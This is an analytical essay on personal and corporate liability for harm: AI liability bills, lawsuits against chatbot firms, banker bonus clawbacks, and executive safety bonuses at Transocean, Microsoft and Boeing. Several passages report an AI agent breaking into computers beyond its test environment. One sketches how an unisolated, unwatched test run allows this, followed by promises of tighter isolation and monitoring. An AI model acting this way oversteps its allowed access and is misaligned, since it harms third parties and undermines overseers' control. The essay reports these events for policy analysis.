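Proving a crime may be difficult. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the same hearing that hacking laws often require proof of intent, a standard that legislators wrote with human offenders in mind. An agent may break into a computer even though nobody at the company intended it to. One way to address this problem is to treat the agent's acts as the developer's own. A critic in *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, an online forum debate, objects that if a dog bites someone,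 its owner should pay the victim's medical bills, but the law should not treat the owner as if he had bitten the victim himself.

The proposal that seems to reach individuals most directly is a model bill for American states from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophes, such as those that kill at least 100 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. Its definition of a developer includes anyone who controls such a company by managing, day to day, how it builds, tests or releases its models, but not passive investors or board members without such a role. On this wording, a chief executive who runs the development work would apparently be liable, along with the company, for the whole harm, however careful he had been.

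Even a very rich executive could not pay most of such a sum, and he might not have to pay the rest himself. The bill cancels contracts that require anyone other than a frontier developer to cover a frontier developer's liability. But the company is a frontier developer, so it could apparently still indemnify its chief executive. Read literally, the same clause might cancel his liability insurance, although the bill's stated concern is with developers who shift liability onto their customers.

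Illinois SB 3444 deals with disasters of much the same size, but would protect a developer from liability for them if it had published a safety plan and had not caused the harm "intentionally or recklessly". OpenAI supports the bill, and told the magazine *Wired* that this approach reduces the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses have the technology. Anthropic opposes it as a "get-out-of-jail-free card", according to Munis (2026) in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*. Experts told Munis in April that the bill was unlikely to pass. The law professor Anat Lior called the bar for developers very low, because it would be very hard to prove that a developer had caused such harm intentionally.

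Slabe proposes a new crime that only a company could commit. Prosecutors would have to prove that the company had developed and deployed an AI system that caused serious harm. Internal use would count as deployment. The company would then be guilty unless it proved it had taken reasonable precautions. Slabe chose this design partly because an AI system has no guilty mind for a court to examine. Executives would suffer indirectly, through their careers and reputations. Slabe does not oppose punishing individuals in principle. As an adviser in Australia, he led the introduction of workplace manslaughter laws under which a company officer can go to prison for up to 25 years.

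The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is much weaker. The heads of several large AI companies signed it, but its commitments to internal controls, independent audits and board oversight apply to companies, and as described it puts no duty on any named person. President Trump called it "morally binding", but Tsetis points out that it is voluntary. He contrasts this with financial reporting, where an AI executive who misstates revenue to investors can be personally liable.

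Financial reporting may be the most useful model. Since 2002, American law has required the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company to personally certify its accounts, and knowingly certifying false accounts is a crime. A similar rule could require an AI company's chief executive to sign a statement of which safety tests the company ran and their results. Like the engineer's seal on test results, this would give a named person a duty they could carry out.

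### Could a court find the person who decided?

The case for suing individuals is unusually strong when founders can leave. Shazeer and De Freitas had returned to Google before Garcia sued, so a penalty on Character Technologies would have hurt a company that they no longer ran and that could not cut their pay or dismiss them. If Garcia's account is right, they also knew why a more cautious company had refused to release similar technology. Few AI cases will involve founders who built the product, heard the objections, left their employer to release it anyway and earned a fortune.

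In a larger company, knowledge of a danger may be spread among several people. Suppose one engineer knows that a test environment has a route to the internet, another knows that nobody is watching the weekend runs, and the chief executive knows only that the tests are on schedule. Together they know enough to foresee a break-in, but no one of them does. All three would escape conviction under a rule that punishes only people who knew of the danger. The Park doctrine would apply to the chief executive if he had the power to fix the problem, though a jury might doubt that he deserved a criminal conviction.

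A company under pressure may try to protect its chief executive by appointing a head of safety to sign every release, giving him no power to delay one, and blaming him afterwards. Legislators could reduce this risk by making whoever can stop a release liable for it, and by treating a safety chief's written objection as a defence. That would shift responsibility towards the person who overruled him.

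Fear of lawsuits may also make it harder to hire good people for such posts, as it does with company directors. Tsetis replies that legal responsibility helped his business by earning consumers' trust. But he is a founder whose company succeeded, and his experience leaves out the entrepreneurs whom liability deterred. Liability would probably deter safety staff the most, because they would take on the legal risk without the founder's chance of a huge reward.

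Written warnings are a more immediate concern, because plaintiffs are already using them. Kentucky treats a published paper about LaMDA's unfinished safety work as evidence against two of the people who wrote it. In Garcia's case, the judge held that Google employees' research and reports on the dangers of its models could support an inference that Google knew Character.AI was defective. If a company ignored its researchers, a court should see what they wrote. But a lawyer who read those filings might well advise AI researchers to publish less and to raise concerns by phone rather than in writing.

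Slabe's proposal could reduce this problem because the company would have to prove that it took reasonable precautions. It could hardly do that without records of the dangers it found and what it did about them. Warnings would then help the defence if they led to a fix. Ignored warnings would still help the prosecution, so staff would have some reason to make sure somebody acted on them.

### Did the lawsuits change the products?

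Character.AI made its biggest reported change a year after Garcia sued. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would bar under-18s from open-ended chats with its characters by 24 November. Kentucky says the restriction is easy to evade with a false birthdate, but it was still a costly step for an app popular with teenagers.

The founders' personal exposure is unlikely to explain the decision, because other people made it after the founders had left the company. Those people did have to worry about the company's liability, and by then they also faced bad publicity and political pressure. The day before, senators had introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. The company had also responded quickly to an ordinary legal threat against it that autumn, removing Disney's characters after a letter from Disney's lawyers.

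OpenAI offers a closer test, since Altman still runs it. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI and Altman in California. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT the following month. The timing suggests the suit, or the publicity around it, had some influence. But OpenAI was a defendant too and its reputation was suffering, so it would have had good reason to act even if the parents had not sued Altman.

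Pressure on the company also seems to have prompted the changes that followed the Hugging Face break-in. In a report of 26 August 2026, OpenAI promised more isolated test environments, tighter limits on internet access and more monitoring. Alabama had subpoenaed the company two days earlier, and fifteen states had demanded records and tighter controls. California had not yet announced its investigation, and Florida was already suing Altman, but over harm to ChatGPT's users.

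To isolate the effect of personal liability, researchers would need to compare companies whose executives were sued personally with similar companies whose executives were not. There are too few cases for that, and plaintiffs who name an executive almost always sue the company as well.

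## Deferred bonuses and clawbacks for bankers since 2008

A company that has not yet paid a bonus can usually cancel it without suing anyone. Regulators have applied this idea to bankers since the financial crisis of 2008, so banking offers the longest test of making people bear risk through their pay. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. Its *CP16/24* (2024) lists bonuses that encouraged excessive risk among the factors that contributed to the crisis.

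Not everyone accepts this account. The heads of the banks that failed worst held large stakes in them and lost fortunes when the share prices collapsed. If those stakes didn't deter them from taking the risks, deferring more of their pay might not have either.

### What executives lost in the crisis and what they had already taken

In January 2008 Lehman Brothers' chief executive, Richard Fuld, held 10.8 million of its shares. They had been worth $931 million at the previous year's peak price and became worthless when Lehman filed for bankruptcy that September. James Cayne, who ran Bear Stearns until January 2008, lost more than $900 million on paper before JPMorgan bought the bank in an emergency sale. Some commentators concluded that these men must have misjudged the danger, since nobody would knowingly gamble so much of his own money.

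Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, used company filings to add up how much five top executives at each bank had taken out through bonuses and share sales before the collapse. The totals cover 2000 to 2008 and are in 2009 dollars.

| Five top executives | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bonuses, 2000–2008 | $327 million | $164 million |
| Net proceeds from shares and options, 2000–2008 | $1,106 million | $850 million |
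| Total taken out | about $1.4 billion | about $1 billion |
| Value of their holdings at the start of 2000 | about $800 million | about $600 million |

Fuld alone received about $62 million in cash bonuses and $461 million from his shares and options. Neither bank took back any bonuses after the profits they were based on had largely disappeared. Both teams made large net gains over the whole period, while people who held the banks' shares throughout lost most of their investment.

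Both banks already made executives wait five years to sell the shares they were awarded. But the boom lasted longer than that, so an executive awarded shares in 2000 could sell them in 2005, while the price was still rising.

*Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis* (Fahlenbrach and Stulz, 2010) studied 95 large American banks. At the end of 2006, the median chief executive held shares and options in his bank worth $35.6 million, and the typical holding was about eight times a year's pay. If large stakes had made chief executives careful, the banks whose chief executives had the most to lose should have done better in the crisis.

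Banks whose chief executives held larger stakes in them seem to have done worse in the financial crisis. Fahlenbrach and Stulz measured each stake by how many dollars the chief executive would gain if the share price rose by 1 percent. Shares in banks where this figure was one standard deviation higher returned 9.6 percentage points less between July 2007 and December 2008. The result was weaker when they measured the stake as a percentage of the bank, and they found no reliable link between cash bonuses and performance after adjusting for features such as the bank's size.

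The chief executives also did not sell their shares in time. They lost an average of $31.5 million on them by the end of 2008, although a few very large losses raised that average and the median loss was $5.1 million. More than three-quarters reported no sales, and Fahlenbrach and Stulz found no sign that any had hedged against a fall in the share price.

One reason for caution about Fahlenbrach and Stulz's findings is that they valued chief executives' stakes at boom prices. If a bank had grown quickly by taking risks, its chief executive's stake would have been worth more, so the risk-taking may partly explain the stake's value. Fahlenbrach and Stulz adjusted for each bank's share performance in 2006, but the boom had begun years earlier.

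The two studies hardly conflict on the facts. One counts losses from the end of 2006, and the other counts everything the executives received from 2000, so Fuld could lose $931 million from the peak and still have taken out more than half a billion. Both conclude that the executives did not foresee the collapse, but they differ on the role of incentives. Fahlenbrach and Stulz argue that a poor match between the interests of chief executives and shareholders cannot be blamed for the crisis. Bebchuk and colleagues reply that people who regularly cash out have a reason to raise this year's profits even if that makes a later disaster more likely. They concede that the executives may have failed to see the risks.

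Deferral delays the cash, which weakens the reason to chase this year's profits but does not help executives to see the risks.

Shares also expose bankers to only part of a bank's losses. Modern bankers do not have the double liability that New England's bank presidents had, so once their shares are nearly worthless, further losses fall on creditors or taxpayers. Fahlenbrach and Stulz note earlier research suggesting that tying managers' pay more closely to the share price could make the financial system less stable, because shareholders can profit from risks that deposit insurance partly covers.

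### How the British rules work

Britain's rules apply to "material risk takers", the staff whose work can significantly affect a bank's risks. These include the most senior managers and people who can approve large loans or trades, and banks must also consider anyone among their best-paid 0.3 percent. Small banks are exempt from deferral. So are individuals who earn no more than £660,000 in total and receive no more than 33 percent of it as bonuses.

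If a banker at a large bank earns a £1 million bonus, the Prudential Regulation Authority's rulebook requires the bank to defer at least 40 percent of the first £660,000 and 60 percent of the rest, a total of £468,000. The bank must spread the deferred payments over at least four years, so the banker can receive no more than £117,000 of that money each year. At least half of the whole bonus must be in shares or similar instruments, whose value normally falls if the bank does badly.

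Until an instalment of a deferred bonus is due, the bank can reduce it, which is known as malus. The bank should do this if there is reasonable evidence that the banker misbehaved or made a serious error, if the bank or the banker's unit suffers a serious financial downturn, or if either has a serious failure of risk management, even one that cost the bank nothing. The bank should also freeze the payments while it investigates.

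Malus can apply to people who did not directly cause a failure. In its guidance, the Prudential Regulation Authority asks banks to consider cutting the bonuses of people who should have known about the failure and did too little about it, and of senior staff who were indirectly responsible.

Clawback covers the whole bonus, including the £532,000 the banker received at the start. It lasts for seven years from the award, and the bank can extend it to ten for a senior manager if an investigation is under way. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Clawback* (2014) first proposed this extension. The grounds for clawback are narrower than for malus, since a financial downturn alone is not enough. But the bank must make all reasonable efforts to recover the money, even if the banker has left.

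The rules also close some obvious loopholes. Bankers must promise not to use insurance or personal investments to protect themselves against losing their bonuses. When a banker changes jobs, the new employer often replaces the deferred bonus he gives up. The new contract must let that employer reduce or recover the replacement if the old employer later decides it would have reduced or recovered the original bonus.

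### The shorter wait adopted in 2025

In October 2025 British regulators cut the longest wait for a senior banker's full bonus from eight years to four, according to the Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025* (2025). The eight years consisted of a seven-year deferral and up to a year in which the banker could not sell his shares. The regulators had proposed a five-year deferral for senior managers but shortened it further after banks responded.

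The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS21/25* (2025) gives the reasons. In the regulator's analysis of recent cases, 70 percent of the bad outcomes of risk-taking came to light within four years of the decision, but fewer than half did so within three, so it rejected a request for a three-year minimum. It also wanted British rules to be closer to those abroad so that banks could compete for staff.

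The same figures show a weakness in the new schedule. More than half of the problems emerge after three years. By then the banker with the £1 million bonus has received three of his four instalments, and the bank can cancel only the last £117,000. Under the old rules for the best-paid senior managers, it would have deferred £600,000 and paid none of it in the first three years.

The PRA points out that banks can still cut unpaid bonuses from later years, and that clawback continues after deferral ends. But a banker who has left may have no later bonuses to cut, and recovering a bonus he has already spent is much harder than withholding an unpaid one. The new minimum deferral period is also a year shorter than the wait that Bear Stearns and Lehman imposed on their own share awards.

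### The American rule and its narrow trigger

American law ties clawback to mistakes in a company's accounts. The SEC adopted a rule in October 2022 that applies to listed companies in every industry. If a company has to restate its accounts because of a material error, it must recover any bonus pay from the previous three financial years that executives would not have received on the correct figures.

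Executives have to repay the excess even if they did nothing wrong. The SEC acknowledged that this could affect officers who had no direct role in the error, but reasoned that they should not keep money they had received by mistake (quoted in Cooley PubCo, 2022). The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, an older law, allowed clawback only if misconduct had caused the restatement, according to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2022).

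A bank could lend recklessly, report every loan accurately and collapse without triggering the American rule. In Britain, a serious failure of risk management would be enough to trigger a clawback, but the bank would have to judge how responsible each person was. The American rule requires no such judgment, so it is harder for a friendly board to avoid, but it doesn't cover most of the ways an executive can cause harm.

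A narrow trigger can also change how executives mislead investors. *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management* (2015), by Chan, Chen and colleagues, studied similar clawbacks that many American companies had adopted voluntarily before the SEC rule. After adopting a clawback, companies relied less on accounting judgments to inflate their profits, such as assuming that more customers would pay their bills. But they did more to raise profits through business decisions, such as cutting research. Those decisions can leave the accounts accurate, so they never lead to a restatement.

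Total manipulation did not fall. Profits and share prices improved, but the gains reversed after about three years. These companies had chosen to adopt clawbacks, so they may have differed from others in ways that also affected their behaviour. Even so, one would expect this shift if executives were avoiding the penalty.

### Wells Fargo's fake accounts

The best-known clawback at an American bank followed sales abuses at Wells Fargo rather than a restatement of accounts. The bank wanted each household to have eight of its products. Branch staff had demanding sales targets and feared losing their jobs if they missed them, so some opened deposit accounts and credit cards that customers had never requested. The *Los Angeles Times* exposed the sales pressure in December 2013, and the city of Los Angeles sued the bank in 2015.

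In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million in penalties to regulators and the city. It had fired about 5,300 people over the practice, most of them junior. But Carrie Tolstedt, who had run the branch network, was about to retire and keep her shares, and the chief executive, John Stumpf, still had his job.

That changed after senators attacked Stumpf at a hearing. A week later the board cancelled about $41 million in shares he had not yet received and about $19 million of Tolstedt's. He resigned in October. In April 2017, after a longer investigation, the board clawed back another $28 million the bank had paid him the year before. It also cancelled $47 million of Tolstedt's unused share options. With the cuts to other executives' pay, the total came to more than $180 million.

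Of the roughly $135 million that Stumpf and Tolstedt lost, Wells Fargo had already paid out only $28 million, all of it to Stumpf. Cancelling the rest was much simpler than recovering that money, which is a good practical argument for deferral. The SEC's later clawback rule would probably have recovered nothing, because the fake accounts had brought in only a few million dollars in fees and did not force the bank to restate its profits.

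The board acted nearly three years after the newspaper's report and only under intense political pressure, so an executive in 2013 had little reason to expect such a loss. Branch staff faced a much more immediate personal risk from missing sales targets, which pushed some of them to deceive customers.

Regulators later imposed penalties that did not depend on the board. In 2020 Stumpf agreed to a $17.5 million fine and a lifetime ban from banking. Tolstedt, like Joe Sullivan at Uber, was convicted for hiding a problem from a regulator. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to obstructing a bank examination and received three years' probation.

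### What happens when the bonus rules change

Bank of England researchers and a colleague at the London School of Economics tested bonus rules in a laboratory (Harris, Mercieca and colleagues, 2019, *How do bonus structures affect risk and effort choices?*). Participants first invested an imaginary inheritance, which showed how much risk they would take with their own money. They then chose investments for an imaginary bank and could earn real bonuses.

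The researchers randomly divided the participants into three groups. One group received a share of any profit and no penalty for losses, the second received the same share up to a maximum, and the third lost the bonus if the investment failed in the next period, which imitated malus. People with the unrestricted bonus took more risk than they had with the inheritance. Those with a cap or malus chose the riskiest investments less often than the unrestricted group.

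But the restrictions stopped making a clear difference when the researchers paid bonuses only to people whose investments reached a high target. All three groups then took more risk, probably because a safe investment could not reach the target and so would earn no bonus anyway. In a second experiment with 253 people, Harris, Tanaka and Soane also found that malus and a cap did much less to restrain those who had to outperform their peers. People became more careful, however, when their bonus also required their team to avoid a loss.

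The cap also discouraged effort in the first experiment, where participants could do tedious arithmetic to reveal more investments to choose from. Nearly 20 percent of the capped group attempted no sums, compared with 7 percent of the malus group and 9 percent of the unrestricted group. The bonuses were small and neither experiment tested clawback, but the results suggest that a regulator needs to consider how people earn a bonus as well as how they can lose it.

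Banks can also rearrange pay in ways that laboratory participants cannot. From 2014 the European Union, which then included Britain, capped bankers' bonuses at 100 percent of fixed pay, or 200 percent if shareholders agreed, but did not limit total pay. In *Does the bonus cap work?*, Harris, Sakalauskaite and Tanaka (2023) found that when bankers' bonuses approached the upper limit, major British banks raised their fixed pay faster and their bonuses more slowly, so their total pay rose about as much as their colleagues' did. Only about 4 percent of the risk takers who received bonuses were that close to the limit in any year.

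This adjustment partly defeats the purpose of malus and clawback, because a bank cannot normally cancel a salary. Harris, Sakalauskaite and Tanaka found no clear evidence that the cap had reduced risk-taking, although they lacked the data to rule it out. One study they review found that European banks' risk-adjusted performance worsened after the cap. Britain abolished the cap in 2023, and the PRA hopes that shorter deferral will also encourage banks to pay more in bonuses and less in salary.

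A Bank of England study of six major banks found some evidence that longer deferral led to higher total pay, as Fortune (2022) reported. Bankers presumably wanted compensation for the wait and for the risk of losing the money. They still have an incentive to be cautious, because the bank can cancel the deferred part, but the higher pay makes that caution more expensive for shareholders.

Pay rules face a more serious problem when the bank itself wants its staff to take risks, for example because it expects the government to rescue it. In a theoretical model that Harris, Sakalauskaite and Tanaka describe, such a bank can offset the threat of clawback by offering bonuses that rise faster than profits, so that the possible gain from a gamble again outweighs the possible loss. Pay rules are therefore likely to be least effective at these banks, where regulators need them most.

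### Naming the responsible person in advance

A bank that wants to cut somebody's bonus must first work out who was responsible. After 2008 a British parliamentary commission complained that senior bankers had escaped blame by pleading ignorance or pointing to collective decisions. The Senior Managers Regime, which began for banks in 2016 and later spread to most of the financial industry, tries to establish who is responsible before anything goes wrong.

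Regulators must approve each senior manager before he starts. He has a written statement of the areas he is responsible for, and the bank must show regulators how its managers' statements fit together. When the bank breaks a rule in his area, regulators can fine or ban him if they prove that he did not take the steps reasonably expected of someone in his position. An earlier version of the law would have made the manager prove that he had acted reasonably, but Parliament dropped that requirement before the regime began.

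The regime makes it harder for everyone to blame someone else, as the firms did after the Grenfell fire. A manager can delegate work but must choose a suitable person and check that it gets done.

Regulators have used these powers against very few senior managers. The first was Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays. Regulators fined him about £642,000 in 2018 for trying to identify a whistleblower. In June 2025 a tribunal upheld a ban and a £1.1 million fine against him for recklessly approving a misleading letter to the regulator about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. Both cases concerned his own conduct, not a risk his bank had taken.

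The case of Carlos Abarca is a better test of the regime's main idea. He was responsible for information technology at TSB, a British bank, when a move to a new computer system in April 2018 left many customers unable to use their accounts. The PRA found that he had not done enough to check that the supplier was ready, and fined him £81,620 in April 2023, five years after the failure. TSB itself had to pay £48.65 million.

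So few cases could mean that managers have become more careful, or that regulators find it hard to prove what reasonable steps would have been. In the PRA's own 2020 evaluation, about 95 percent of the firms surveyed said the regime had improved individual behaviour. But those firms were answering their own supervisor, and the evaluation had no comparable group of banks outside the regime. An international review in 2021 found that Britain's pay rules met global standards, and it recommended linking them more closely to the Senior Managers Regime.

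Under the 2025 reforms, banks must take account of how senior managers performed in their own areas when setting their bonuses, including how they dealt with problems the PRA had raised. Banks must also consider cutting the pay of managers further up the chain after a failure. Two respondents to the PRA's plans warned of a "tick-list" mentality if managers' formal statements had to include every problem the PRA had raised, and the regulator agreed to accept other records for deciding bonuses.

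By then, ministers had decided that the wider regime involved too much paperwork. In July 2025 they and the regulators proposed changes meant to eventually halve its administrative burden, while keeping the principle that a named person is responsible for each part of a bank.

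## Executive bonuses tied to safety records

Malus and clawback take pay away from bankers after a failure, while many industrial companies pay executives extra each year for a good safety record. The best-known case is Transocean, the drilling contractor that owned the Deepwater Horizon. On 20 April 2010 the rig exploded off Louisiana, killing eleven workers and starting a huge oil spill. In its next annual proxy statement to shareholders, Transocean (2011) reported that 2010 had been "the best year in safety performance in our Company's history" by its two main injury statistics, and it paid its executives safety bonuses for the year.

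### How a year with a disaster could score well

Each executive had a target bonus, which for the chief executive, Steven Newman, equalled his salary. Safety accounted for a quarter of it, split evenly between an injury rate and a severity rate. A good result on any measure could earn up to twice the target for that part. Transocean's *Form 10-K/A* (2011), an amended annual report, gives the results:

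| Measure | Share of target bonus | Score | Added to bonus (% of target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injury rate | 12.5% | 95.2%, cut to 0 by the board | 0 |
| Severity rate | 12.5% | 134.8% | 16.8 |
| Cash flow | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Cost of new rigs | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| New business software | 15% | about 187% | 28.0 |
| Total | 100% | | 44.8 |

(The company put the software score at 173 percent, but the scores it gave for the three parts of that measure work out at 187, which fits the total.)

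The injury rate is the number of recordable injuries and illnesses for every 200,000 hours worked. A case is recordable if it kills a worker, keeps them off the job, limits the work they can do, or needs more than minor first aid. A death therefore counts the same as a cut that needs stitches. Transocean's employees worked 40.4 million hours in 2010, so the rate of 0.74 represents about 150 cases. Nine of the eleven people killed were Transocean employees, and their deaths added less than 0.05 to the rate.

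Transocean devised the severity rate itself. After an incident, the managers in charge of the rig assigned points for how much harm it could have done, from 1 for minor first aid to 30 for a death, and the company reviewed their scores. The points for 2010 totaled 7,133. Even if each of the nine deaths received the full 30 points, they made up less than 4 percent of the total. On that scale, the company would still have beaten its severity target if another 17 employees had died. Neither the severity rate nor the company's other safety measure counted the oil spill.

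The injury rate fell from 0.86 in 2008 to 0.77 in 2009 and 0.74 in 2010, while the number of employees killed rose from two to four to nine. Three years are too few to prove that the two tend to move in opposite directions, but anyone watching the injury rate would have had no warning of the explosion.

### What happened to the bonuses

Under the formula, the executives would have received 115 percent of their safety target. Because of the deaths, Newman recommended cancelling the half of the safety payment that depended on the injury rate, and the board's compensation committee agreed. That reduced their total bonus from about 57 percent of its target to 44.8 percent.

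The committee had been stricter in earlier years, when there were fewer deaths. It paid nothing for safety in 2008, largely because of that year's fatalities, and no executive bonuses for 2009. According to Fortune's *Bonuses come first at Transocean* (2011), the company said it had withheld the 2009 bonuses partly to give executives a stronger incentive to avoid fatal accidents. The Deepwater Horizon exploded within months. Withholding all bonuses was the harshest penalty possible under the bonus plan, and it did not prevent the disaster, though one accident cannot show that the penalty had no effect.

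The five top executives received a total of $898,282 in bonuses for 2010. After several days of bad publicity, the senior executives said they would donate their safety bonuses to a fund for the victims' families, as Dittrick reported in *Transocean executives to donate safety bonuses*. The Society of Environmental Journalists' *Transocean Execs Give Up Fraction of Their Bonuses* (2011) put the donation at about $250,000, roughly a quarter of the total, which matches the weight of safety in the target. But safety accounted for about 38 percent of the payout, or some $337,000, because cash flow and new rigs had earned nothing.

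The SEC spent months asking the company to justify its "best year" claim. It also asked why the committee had paid safety bonuses for 2010 after withholding them for the two previous years, according to an August letter from Transocean (2011). That November, the amended report left out the claim and added the number of deaths in each year.

The safety bonuses were small compared with the rest of the executives' pay. Safety accounted for $225,000 of Newman's $7.2 million target package for 2010, or about 3 percent. Most of the package was in share options and share awards, and Transocean's share price fell from about $87 at the start of the year to about $64 by the autumn. The explosion probably cost him far more through his shares than it could have through the safety formula. As with the bank chiefs in 2008, a large shareholding was not enough to prevent the disaster.

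### The trouble with counting rare events

A company that has about 150 recordable injuries a year can tell fairly soon whether the number is falling, but explosions are too rare to track this way. Suppose a careful driller has a 2 percent chance of a disaster each year and a careless one has a 4 percent chance. The careful driller will get through five years without a disaster about 90 percent of the time, and the careless one about 82 percent. A board that pays bonuses for five years without a disaster will therefore reward the careless driller almost as often as the careful one.

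Companies count small injuries partly because they hope that whatever prevents them will also prevent disasters. Sometimes it will, because a tidy and well-trained crew is likely to be better at preventing both. But handrails and gloves won't fix a faulty blowout preventer, the stack of valves that is supposed to seal a well in an emergency.

Transocean's formula also rewarded an executive more for preventing small injuries than for preventing a disaster. At Newman's salary of $900,000, getting the injury rate 10 percent below its target would have raised his bonus by $56,250. If the yearly chance of a disaster was 4 percent, and a disaster would have cost him his entire $225,000 safety bonus, halving that chance would have been worth $4,500 to him on average. He had other reasons to fear an explosion, but the safety bonus added very little to them.

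BP's refinery in Texas City had a similar scheme for its workers, whose bonuses depended on low injury rates. In March 2005 an explosion there killed 15 people and injured 180. *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, reports that an independent panel later found workers had been afraid to report dangerous conditions.

### Do the rewards hide injuries or prevent them?

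There is little evidence that paying people for low injury counts leads them to report fewer injuries, though the effect seems obvious. GAO found only six American studies, published between 2001 and 2011, that evaluated safety rewards. Two of them looked at reporting, and neither found an effect. Only one of those two concerned rewards for low counts, and it relied on nurses' impressions of how often people in their workplaces reported injuries.

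The claim that safety bonuses lead to under-reporting rests mostly on expert opinion. GAO interviewed more than 50 researchers, officials and representatives of unions and industry. Several warned that workers may hide an injury if it is minor and the reward is large, and that the pressure is worse when the whole team loses its bonus over one person's injury. This is hard to test because researchers usually cannot see the medical records that would identify workers who were hurt but did not report it. The closest to direct evidence comes from a large retail chain, where testing workers for drugs after an accident seemed to discourage them from reporting minor injuries. Drug testing is a threat rather than a reward, but it gave workers a similar reason not to report.

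Three of the six studies found fewer injuries where companies offered rewards. Two of the three combined rewards for low injury counts with rewards for safe behaviour, such as pointing out a hazard, so they cannot show which kind worked. The third separated them and found fewer injuries with rewards for safe behaviour but no effect from rewards for low counts. The researchers acknowledged that some of the apparent improvement may have been due to injuries going unreported.

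So under-reporting is plausible but poorly measured, and there is hardly any good evidence that paying for low injury counts makes work safer. The practice was common anyway, and GAO estimated that 22 percent of American manufacturers rewarded workers for low counts in 2010. Among manufacturers working under contract, 38 percent did so if customers had asked to see their injury rates and 13 percent if they had not, which suggests that pressure for low counts often comes from outside the company.

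These schemes were for workers. Executives do not decide whether a deckhand reports a sprained wrist, but they can set targets for the managers who record injuries, much as Wells Fargo's leaders set sales targets for its branches. At Transocean, the people who rated an incident's severity also ran the rig where it happened.

### Security and pay at Microsoft

Microsoft tied executive pay to security after two breaches. In 2023 Chinese hackers used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of senior American officials, and a government review board later concluded that the company could have prevented the breach. In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that Russian hackers had been reading the email of some of its executives.

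That June its president, Brad Smith, told Congress that from July, security would determine a third of the individual-performance part of each senior executive's annual bonus. The board's compensation committee would judge the results, with advice from an independent assessor. This arrangement is better than Transocean's in one respect, because someone outside the company advises on the score.

The amount at stake is small, however. The individual part made up 30 percent of chief executive Satya Nadella's cash bonus, so security made up 10 percent. At target, the security portion was worth about $750,000, less than 1 percent of the roughly $96 million he received for the year to June 2025.

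Nadella lost much more before the rule took effect. He asked the board to reduce his cash bonus for the year to June 2024 because of the breaches, and it paid him about $5.2 million, roughly half of what he would otherwise have received. The following year his cash bonus rose to $9.56 million. AllMind AI, a financial news service, reports that the committee scored his operational performance at 151.67 percent of target. That score also covered goals other than security, so it is a poor measure of how secure the company had become. In a letter quoted by Windows Central, the committee praised his team for driving growth through "innovation, security, and quality".

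In July 2025, just after that bonus year ended, hackers used flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, to break into hundreds of organisations. The attack came too late to affect that year's score, though a later committee could take it into account. Nadella's total pay fell to $90.6 million in the year to June 2026, but *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the drop to weaker revenue from Xbox, Microsoft's games business.

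### Boeing's larger share

Boeing gave safety much more weight. In January 2024 a door plug, a panel covering an unused doorway, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. Investigators found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug for a repair and put it back without four bolts meant to hold it in place.

Within months, Boeing changed the annual bonus plan for its managers and other non-union staff. In the division that builds airliners, safety and quality would now determine 60 percent of the bonus. Previously, financial results had determined 75 percent, and the rest had depended on safety, quality and other operational goals. An executive in that division who met every financial target could now lose most of his bonus because of bad workmanship. At Microsoft, a complete failure on security would cost Nadella only a tenth of his bonus.

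Boeing also tracks more useful measures. Under a recovery plan it gave the Federal Aviation Administration in May 2024, it counts the hours its staff spend redoing faulty work and the number of unfinished jobs on aircraft leaving the factory. These measures relate directly to the door plug accident, which followed a repair done out of the normal order, and they change from month to month even when no plane is damaged. However, factory staff record them, and a count based on the paperwork would have missed the plug's removal because it was not properly documented.

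It is too early to credit the bonus plan with any improvement. The regulator also limited production of the 737 MAX and put more inspectors in the factory, and either step could have had a larger effect than the bonuses.

### What a better indicator would need

Independent measurement matters most where the people being paid can influence the score. An outside inspector could arrive at a drilling rig unannounced, test the blowout preventer and ask the crew to run an emergency drill. The rig's managers would find it much harder to improve those results with paperwork than to improve a severity score they had assigned themselves.

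An indicator should also give credit for problems that staff report. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety regulator, prefers rewards for identifying hazards or helping to investigate near misses, according to Insurance Journal's *Do Safety Incentives Discourage Reporting of Job Injuries?* (2012). Its examples are modest, such as T-shirts for members of a safety committee. Larger rewards might lead people to submit trivial reports, so a company would do better to pay for serious faults that its own staff found and fixed before an outsider discovered them. Staff would still need protection from punishment, as in aviation, since few people will risk their jobs for a small bonus.

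Precautions need their own weight in the bonus formula because, unlike disasters, they can be checked every year. But targets for them can be too easy to meet. The most generous part of Transocean's 2010 bonus was for its new business software, and it paid double if at least 98 percent of the relevant employees completed their training. Exactly 98 percent did. A safety measure based on completed courses would probably have produced a similar result, so it would be better to test whether the crew can shut down a well than to count how many attended the class.

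Bonuses still have to depend partly on outcomes, or an executive could collect a full bonus for taking precautions in a year when those precautions failed. Transocean's committee had the power to cancel the whole bonus, and used it after four deaths but not after nine. A rule set in writing before the year began could have required the committee to cancel the bonus after any fatal explosion or major spill, and to use the formula in other years.

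## Shares and deferred pay at AI companies

Most of the pay Transocean offered its chief executive was in shares and options. Frontier AI developers pay in much the same way, but on a far larger scale. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, first sold shares to the public in November 2026. At the offer price, its 5,300 employees held shares worth an estimated $232 billion. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth* (Fore, 2026) puts the average at roughly $44 million per employee, but at least 400 early hires had $100 million or more.

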